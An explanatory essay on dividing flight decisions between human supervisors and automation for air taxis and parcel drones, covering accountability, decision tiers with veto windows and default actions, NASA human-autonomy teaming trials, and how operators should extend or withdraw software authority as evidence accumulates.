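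A supervisor who approves a bad proposal within five seconds is easy to blame, because the record shows who approved it and when. If the supervisor had one aircraft, four minutes to spare, and a message saying that the proposed pad's status was 12 minutes old, approving the diversion without checking the pad was careless. But with 20 aircraft, three other requests waiting, and a screen that said only "nearest suitable pad", the supervisor had little chance to judge the proposal, and the software effectively made the decision. Some of the responsibility then belongs to the company, which chose the number of aircraft, and to the manufacturer, which wrote the message.

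To find out which of these situations they are dealing with, reviewers could give the same proposal to ten other supervisors in a simulator, at the same workload and hidden among good proposals. Safety specialists call this a substitution test. If eight of the ten approve the proposal, dismissing the supervisor who was on duty won't prevent the next accident. The test wouldn't work if the supervisors knew they were looking for a mistake, because they would read every message far more carefully than anyone does on a normal shift.

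### When nobody answers for the decision

Moving accountability from individuals to companies risks the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody seems answerable for what it does. Elish draws this idea from Helen Nissenbaum, who described it in 1996. After an air taxi crash, the programmer might truthfully say that the code met its requirements, the manager that the aircraft was certified, and the supervisor that there were only ten seconds to decide.

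Fining the company may not solve this. At the wages assumed earlier for parcel delivery, cutting the number of drones per supervisor from ten to five would add $1 to the cost of each parcel. An operator making 6,000 deliveries a day would pay about $2.2 million more a year. If it expected a $1 million fine every few years, it would save money by leaving its supervisors overloaded.

The pilots' associations have a good argument here, since a single pilot in command is at least easy to identify. Part 108's operations supervisor would be too. But if the supervisor couldn't refuse extra drones, hold back a software update or ground the fleet, the company would only have shifted the blame from the person at the control desk to a manager who also had little control over what happened.

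A company can avoid this by naming the person who approves each important decision, such as how many aircraft each supervisor may oversee, which emergency landing sites to list and whether to resume flying after a crash. Those people have days to think and can refuse if the company gives them the authority, whereas a supervisor with ten seconds to respond to a prepared manoeuvre on the screen often can't.

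## Sorting the decisions of two flights into tiers

A manager who has days to think can decide much of what an aircraft will do in flight, including when it should request human help. The allocation below lists such decisions for the air taxi bound for Tampa and the drone carrying cookies. It is an illustration, not a regulator's rule, and its times are rough figures for aircraft like these.

### Five questions

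1. How long can the decision wait?
2. How much harm would a wrong choice do, and could anyone undo it?
3. Does the supervisor have information that the software lacks?
4. Will the link work when the aircraft needs an answer?
5. How well have tests shown that the software chooses correctly?

The first criterion is time, because the aircraft has to act alone if the supervisor's answer can't arrive before the last safe moment. When there is time, asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor can add something, such as noticing a child in a camera image.

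What an aircraft does when nobody answers its request for confirmation should depend on the harm that acting or waiting could cause. A drone can wait for confirmation before releasing its parcel, because keeping it hurts nobody. An air taxi that flies on with a weak battery is in more danger every minute, so it needs a safe default action if nobody replies. The same default applies if the communication link drops.

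If a decision can't wait for human confirmation and tests haven't shown that the software makes it well, putting it in any tier won't make the flight safe. The operator has to prevent the decision from arising, for instance by keeping air taxis on routes where a landing pad is always within reach.

| Decision | Harm if the choice is wrong | What a person may know | How well tests can prove the choice |
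|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate for a failed motor | Loss of the aircraft within seconds | Nothing useful in time | Very well, by failing each motor on purpose |
| Avoid a collision | A collision, or a needless swerve | A camera view, seldom in time | Well, in simulated encounters |
| Fire a parachute | A drifting descent that nobody can stop | Very little | Well for the trigger, poorly for where the aircraft lands |
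| Land off-site | Deaths on board or on the ground | Whether people are there | Poorly |
| Divert on a low battery | A needless diversion, or a landing short of the pad | Whether the pad is open | Well for the charge, less well for the pad |
| Fly around a storm | Delay and lost charge | New forecasts, and what controllers will allow | Fairly well |
| Depart from an air traffic instruction | A conflict with traffic the software can't detect | The controller's reasons | Well for collision alerts only |
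| Respond to a passenger's illness | Late treatment | Symptoms and nearby hospitals | Poorly |
| Take off in marginal weather | Possibly a crash | How earlier flights coped | Fairly well |
| Release a parcel near people | An injury | Whether a child is about to run over | Poorly |
| Fly on without a link | Depends on the plan | Nothing the aircraft can receive | Fairly well |

Those answers, together with the time available, lead to this allocation:

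| Decision | Time available | Tier | If nobody answers | What the operator records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate for a failed motor | Under a second | Automated | The aircraft never asks | Motor fault, rotor commands |
| Avoid a collision | Seconds to a minute or more | Human-confirmed at an early caution, emergency at the final alert | Manoeuvres | Both aircraft's tracks, alert times |
| Fire a parachute | A second or two | Emergency | Fires | Height, tilt, rate of fall |
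| Land off-site | Half a minute to two minutes | Emergency, though a supervisor can rule out sites | Lands at the top-ranked site | Ranking, images, sites ruled out |
| Divert on a low battery | 5 minutes | Veto window of 1 minute | Diverts | Charge estimate, age of the pad's status |
| Fly around a storm | 6 minutes | Human-confirmed, then emergency | Takes an agreed detour at the last safe turn | Weather data, detours offered |
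| Depart from an air traffic instruction | Seconds for a collision alert, otherwise minutes | Emergency for a collision alert, otherwise human-confirmed | Follows the instruction, except in a collision alert | Instruction, reason, when the controller learned of it |
| Respond to a passenger's illness | Several minutes | Human-confirmed | Flies on to Tampa unless a passenger confirms a diversion | Calls from the cabin, pads offered |
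| Take off in marginal weather | As long as necessary | Human-confirmed | Stays on the ground | Wind, limits, who approved |
| Release a parcel near people | About a minute of hovering | Human-confirmed | Takes the parcel home | Camera image, objects detected, answer |
| Fly on without a link | None for an answer | Automated, under a plan that a person approved before takeoff | Follows the plan | Time of loss, position, plan |

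Two rows combine human confirmation with an emergency action. In these rows the aircraft waits for approval and, if none comes, acts at the last safe moment. Reviewers should then ask why nobody answered. This differs from a veto window, after which the aircraft acts early if nobody has objected, and letting the time run out is not a failure.

Takeoff in marginal weather should need approval from both the software and the supervisor. The software blocks takeoff if the wind is over the limit, and the supervisor can refuse even if it isn't. Either one causes a short delay, and a manager eager to clear a queue of passengers can't overrule the limit.

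The parcel drone requests human confirmation before releasing a parcel only if its sensors detect a person or an animal nearby, or can't establish whether one is there. It releases the parcel over an empty lawn without confirmation, because a coordinator who had to approve every delivery by ten drones would soon approve them all without looking.

The parachute needs a strict trigger because nobody can undo its deployment. Requiring two independent signs, such as a steep tilt and a fall faster than the rotors should allow, would guard against one faulty sensor.

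In Boeing's concept, an air traffic controller speaks to the air taxi's supervisor, who then enters a new heading or height. The software never receives the controller's reasons. If it calculates that the new heading would drain the battery, it should warn the supervisor, who can ask the controller for another heading. Only a collision alert justifies turning first and explaining to the supervisor afterwards, because ICAO gave such alerts priority over controllers' instructions after the Überlingen collision.

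When a passenger falls ill, the person in the next seat may know the most about what is happening. Boeing plans a help button that connects passengers to staff on the ground and can start an emergency procedure. It would be sensible to have staff and the supervisor choose the pad, and to let a passenger confirm a diversion only if nobody answers. A frightened passenger might divert a flight needlessly, but the aircraft would still land on a proper pad.

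### Rules that people approve before the flight

Most of the table consists of rules that people can approve before takeoff. NASA researchers call such rules working agreements. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, models them on the standard procedures that let two airline pilots who have never met fly together safely. A working agreement sets out the goal, the steps, and who is responsible for each step in a given situation. It can also include conditions, such as letting the software follow a route on its own authority until it detects a possible hazard, when it must ask a person whether to continue.

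Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who study how people work with automation, took a similar idea from team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players work out the details within the limits they have practised. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) defines a play as a plan with goals, tasks and a way of dividing them. A supervisor who calls "medical diversion" doesn't have to specify each turn, because the play already sets out who finds the pad, who alerts the hospital and who tells air traffic control.

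NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) describes software that chooses how much to ask. When a problem comes up, it gets possible solutions from a planning tool and scores them for risk, delay and fuel. It compares the scores with thresholds that people set earlier, which determine one of four settings. A low-battery diversion might use them like this:

| Setting | What the software does | Example of a rule |
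|---|---|---|
| Auto | Acts and informs the operator | The link is down |
| Veto | Acts unless the operator intervenes | A pad has confirmed a free space, with charge to spare |
| Select | Offers several options | Two pads qualify, and a passenger is ill |
| Manual | Leaves the task to the operator | No listed pad is open, and there is time to call an airport |

The software then sorts the solutions first by how much it may do alone, and second by the measure the operator cares about most. This suits a busy supervisor, but it could rank an adequate landing pad that needs no approval above a better one that does. When there are minutes to spare, the better pad should come first.

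Trials of these ideas are encouraging but small. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, asked four airline dispatchers and two pilots to follow up to 30 simulated airliners from the ground. Participants could call 13 plays and made about six diversions in each 50-minute session. When they called the medical play, the software gave more weight to the distance to a hospital. In one case it recommended Cheyenne over Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft but further from trauma care, while Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from its airport. Participants could change the weights with sliders and see how the airport ranking changed.

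All six preferred this version to one without the extra features, and their average confidence in their own diversions rose from 6.3 to 7.8 out of 9, though this doesn't show that the diversions were better. They were reluctant to let the tool decide by itself, and one said it "needs some TLC to be trusted". But they agreed that they would rely on it for a very hard task with little time. People may therefore be most willing to delegate when they have no alternative.

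Battiste, Lachter and colleagues report in *Human-Automation Teaming* that the operators in that trial always carried out the recommendation themselves, so the trial is evidence for plays with human confirmation, not for plays that run alone. The operators' workload was lower with the new features, according to their own ratings and measurements of where they looked. But when 12 airline pilots tried similar tools in a cockpit simulator, they preferred the tools, yet their ratings of awareness, workload and trust showed no difference.

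Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, measured performance as well as opinion. Six pairs of young men shared a group of simulated reconnaissance drones. With plays, they were more accurate and scored higher overall than with manual control or tools for managing the cameras. All played video games regularly, and none had flown an aircraft or operated a drone, so professional supervisors might benefit less, or differently.

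A play helps only if somebody has written one for the situation. Pilots' associations have long raised this objection, and better software doesn't remove it. Each set of plays therefore needs one for events that the others don't cover. That play could pass the problem to the supervisor if there is time, and otherwise send the air taxi to the nearest open pad.

### A car park with people in it

Suppose two motors fail as the air taxi crosses the shore near Tampa, and it can stay up for about 90 seconds. Under Boeing's concept, it could divert to another pad, to a secure emergency site whose status an automated system tracks, or to surveyed open ground, such as a golf course, where few people are likely to be. No pad or secure site is in range. The software ranks a car park first and a golf course second, because it doesn't recognise the awnings in the car park as a market.

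The paths to the two sites separate after 35 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to rank the sites and the link adds 1 second in total, the supervisor has 29 seconds. NASA's remote pilots took about 20 seconds to respond to a caution when handling three aircraft, so the supervisor has time to look at two pictures but do little more.

The supervisor's only task should therefore be to rule out a site with people on it. The screen shows a live image of each site, a countdown, and a button under each image. The supervisor doesn't choose the best site overall, because the software is better at calculating what the aircraft can reach. If the supervisor rules out the car park, the air taxi goes to the golf course. If the supervisor doesn't respond, it lands in the car park. The buttons stop working after 35 seconds, because a later change could leave the aircraft unable to reach either site.

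The supervisor also can't rule out the last remaining site, because the air taxi has to come down somewhere. Training should make this clear, so that a supervisor who sees a crowd in the car park and a golfer on the fairway rules out the car park first.

Whether this check is worth having depends on how safe the second-choice site is. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 such landings, the top-ranked site has people on it that the software missed, and supervisors notice half of these cases. They would prevent one dangerous landing in 100. If they also reject a clear site by mistake 5 times in 100, five flights go to their second choice unnecessarily. Preventing the dangerous landing is worth those five diversions if the second choice is a golf course slightly further away, but perhaps not if it is the water. The screen should therefore offer the buttons only when the second site is nearly as safe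 as the first.

The most useful human decision comes days earlier, when a manager who knows about the Saturday market can take the car park off Saturday's list. The operator could also install a fixed camera there, so that the aircraft wouldn't have to rely on its own sensors to detect whether the site was occupied. Cameras at every site would cost money, but far less than an air taxi.

### A diversion with a veto window

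In the earlier battery example, the air taxi had 14 minutes of charge beyond its reserve and a pad 4 minutes behind it, so it had to turn back within 5 minutes. It may seem natural to give the supervisor all five, but each minute of waiting costs two minutes of spare charge:

| The air taxi turns back after | Spare charge on arrival |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 minute | 8 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
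| 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | None |

The battery estimate could also be wrong. If the true charge is two minutes lower, the last safe moment comes a minute sooner.

A one-minute window is a reasonable compromise. The software proposes the pad, shows when the pad was last confirmed free, and diverts after a minute if nobody objects. If the supervisor is absent, the wait uses very little charge. A supervisor who wants to check something can press "wait", which extends the window to at most four minutes.

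In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had each operator manage four simulated military drones with different levels of automated help. The highest level, management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator steps in, gave the best results on several measures but also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. A veto window therefore suits decisions whose default action is unlikely to do serious harm, such as landing at a working pad, but not releasing a parcel beside a child.

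The operators did worst with a display that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested remedies. They tried to improve the whole schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with what came next, and became overwhelmed. The air taxi supervisor's screen should therefore show this diversion and its countdown, not a plan for the entire fleet.

The default has mild consequences only if the pad is open, so the software should propose only pads confirmed to have a free space within, say, the last two minutes. Boeing already expects vertiport managers to plan landing slots so they can take diverted aircraft.

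Boeing also wants to carry less spare energy than existing instrument flight rules require and compensate by monitoring the battery closely. This saves weight, but because each minute of waiting uses two minutes of charge, cutting five minutes of charge leaves a person two and a half fewer minutes to decide. An operator that cuts reserves therefore reduces human control, even if the supervisor's screen and authority stay the same.

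### A storm, a lost link and a larger fleet

Suppose a storm lies across the route, and the air taxi must turn within six minutes. Human confirmation is useful because the supervisor can call air traffic control and get permission for a detour. The call and the confirmation take two minutes.

If the link drops before the supervisor confirms, the decision moves to the emergency tier. The aircraft automatically transmits a lost-link code, and controllers expect it to follow its last clearance, which leads into the storm. The operator and controllers can agree before takeoff on one detour for each part of the route, so that the aircraft doesn't have to choose between entering the storm and making a turn controllers don't expect. If it reaches the last point where it can safely turn, still without a link and with the storm ahead, it takes the agreed detour.

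A growing fleet can have the same effect even when the link works. The supervisor can finish only three such calls in six minutes, so if six air taxis face the storm at once, three have to turn without confirmation, though the decision may still be listed in the manual as "human-confirmed".

In one experiment by Battiste and colleagues, a person on the ground had to route aircraft around storms and also help a captain with an emergency. Once the captain asked for help, that person concentrated on the one flight and stopped rerouting the others. The researchers concluded that anyone helping an aircraft in trouble should hand over the rest. In a later experiment with 35 airline pilots, helpers who had followed the flight beforehand did no better than helpers who received it with only a short message. This suggests that handovers can work, though the troubled aircraft still had a pilot on board.

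Plays help people direct larger fleets, but only up to a limit. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) had people direct teams of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Participants did better when they could choose freely between plays and direct control, though this took slightly more work. In a further comparison, flexible controls improved results with four robots but not with eight.

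An operator that gives each supervisor six air taxis should therefore openly change the tier for weather detours. Under Boeing's concept, a fleet manager already coordinates the response to weather that affects many flights. That manager could agree on one detour with air traffic control for the whole group. Each air taxi would then take the detour after a veto window, and the supervisor would handle only exceptions, such as an aircraft without enough charge.

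The software could also change tiers by itself when a supervisor is busy. Shively and colleagues suggest including workload among the conditions in a working agreement, but they point out that the supervisor has to know that the division of work has changed, and an alert about it would be one more distraction. With a button or dial, the supervisor would make the change and so would know about it without an alert. Supervisors in trouble may forget to use the control, so it needs a backup. This could be a fixed rule that once a supervisor accepts an emergency, every other aircraft goes to a colleague or switches to its agreed defaults.

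If the parcel drone's coordinator has too many drones to answer within a minute, the drone takes the cookies back to the shop. More drones per coordinator therefore means more failed deliveries, not more injuries. But a company losing money on returned parcels will be tempted to make "release" the default, and it shouldn't until tests show that the drone reliably recognises people.

### Where the four positions disagree

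None of the four camps has published a table like this one, so the placements below extend their arguments to particular cases. They agree on the extremes, since nobody wants to confirm rotor speeds and nobody needs software to approve its own takeoff in a gale. The disputes are in between:

| Decision | Pilot who commands | Supervised automation | Emergency autonomy | Grading by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
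| Divert on a low battery | The pilot picks a pad from a list | The supervisor approves a new plan; the aircraft acts alone on a battery fault | The aircraft diverts if nobody has acted in time | A person confirms until tests support a veto window |
| Land off-site | The pilot chooses | The aircraft chooses; the supervisor may override | The aircraft chooses and acts | The aircraft chooses only with software tested to the strictest level |
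| Respond to illness | The pilot decides | The aircraft starts a response; the supervisor may change it | The aircraft acts only if nobody responds | The software suggests, and a person decides |
| Release a parcel near people | A trained operator confirms | The drone decides; a coordinator may step in | No claim, because the drone can wait | Depends on the test results and on who is below |

People disagree about the battery partly because they are picturing different aircraft. A pilot on board has only one flight to think about, so the aircraft can usually wait safely for the pilot's choice. Under the same rule, an air taxi whose supervisor oversees three aircraft would keep flying away from its pad whenever the other two needed attention. The associations could accept a veto window for uncrewed aircraft without giving up their case for crewed ones, though they would probably reply that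 this is a reason to keep the pilot on board.

They disagree more about the off-site landing, because it is urgent, irreversible and hard to test. Researchers could reduce the disagreement by putting pilots, supervisors and the software through the same 200 simulated motor failures, some with people hidden at the best-looking site, and counting the bad landings. If pilots on board did much better than the software, that would support the associations' view that passenger flights should keep a pilot. If supervisors with 29 seconds to respond did not reduce the number of bad landings, operators could drop the buttons and spend the money on cameras at the sites.

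### Widening and withdrawing authority

The allocation should change as evidence comes in. NASA describes working agreements as a path to full autonomy. As people learn how reliable the software is, they can reduce the margins they keep for error, and fewer situations need a person. Boeing plans a similar gradual handover to outside companies that help keep aircraft apart. Their software would first run in "shadow mode" as an aid to operators, and later take responsibility for separating aircraft.

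A cautious operator could move one decision at a time from shadow mode to human confirmation, then to a veto window, and finally to the automated tier. For example, if an operator makes 6,000 deliveries a day and one in 100 requires a decision about releasing a parcel near people, it collects 60 cases a day, or 3,000 in 50 days. If the software would have made no dangerous release in any of them, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous releases in such cases is below one in 1,000.

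That is still too many for a decision that could injure a child. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take almost 14 years of such deliveries, so the operator would have to add staged tests with dummies and actors. Evidence on air taxis would build up even more slowly. If one flight in 1,000 runs low on charge, a network with 1,000 flights a day would have one case a day and take eight years to reach 3,000 cases. Most of the evidence will have to come from simulators and from faults triggered on purpose.

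Agreement between supervisors and software is weak evidence that the software decides well, because supervisors may be approving everything. In shadow mode, supervisors should decide before they see the software's choice. Once they are confirming proposals, reviewers should also check the proposals they refused. If 190 of 200 refusals were needless and the other ten prevented only short delays, requiring confirmation does more harm than good, and a veto window would probably work better.

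Withdrawing authority should be much faster than extending it. One dangerous proposal that nobody can explain is reason enough to move a decision back a tier the same day. A new sensor, a major software update, a move to another city or more aircraft per supervisor should also send it back until new tests are done.

An operator can return a decision from software to a person only if the person has time to make it. An operator that loses confidence in its software for releasing parcels can have coordinators approve every drop near people and accept slower deliveries. If it loses confidence in collision avoidance, it can't hand that decision to a coordinator who would have only ten seconds to act. It has to ground the drones or fly them only where no other aircraft can be.
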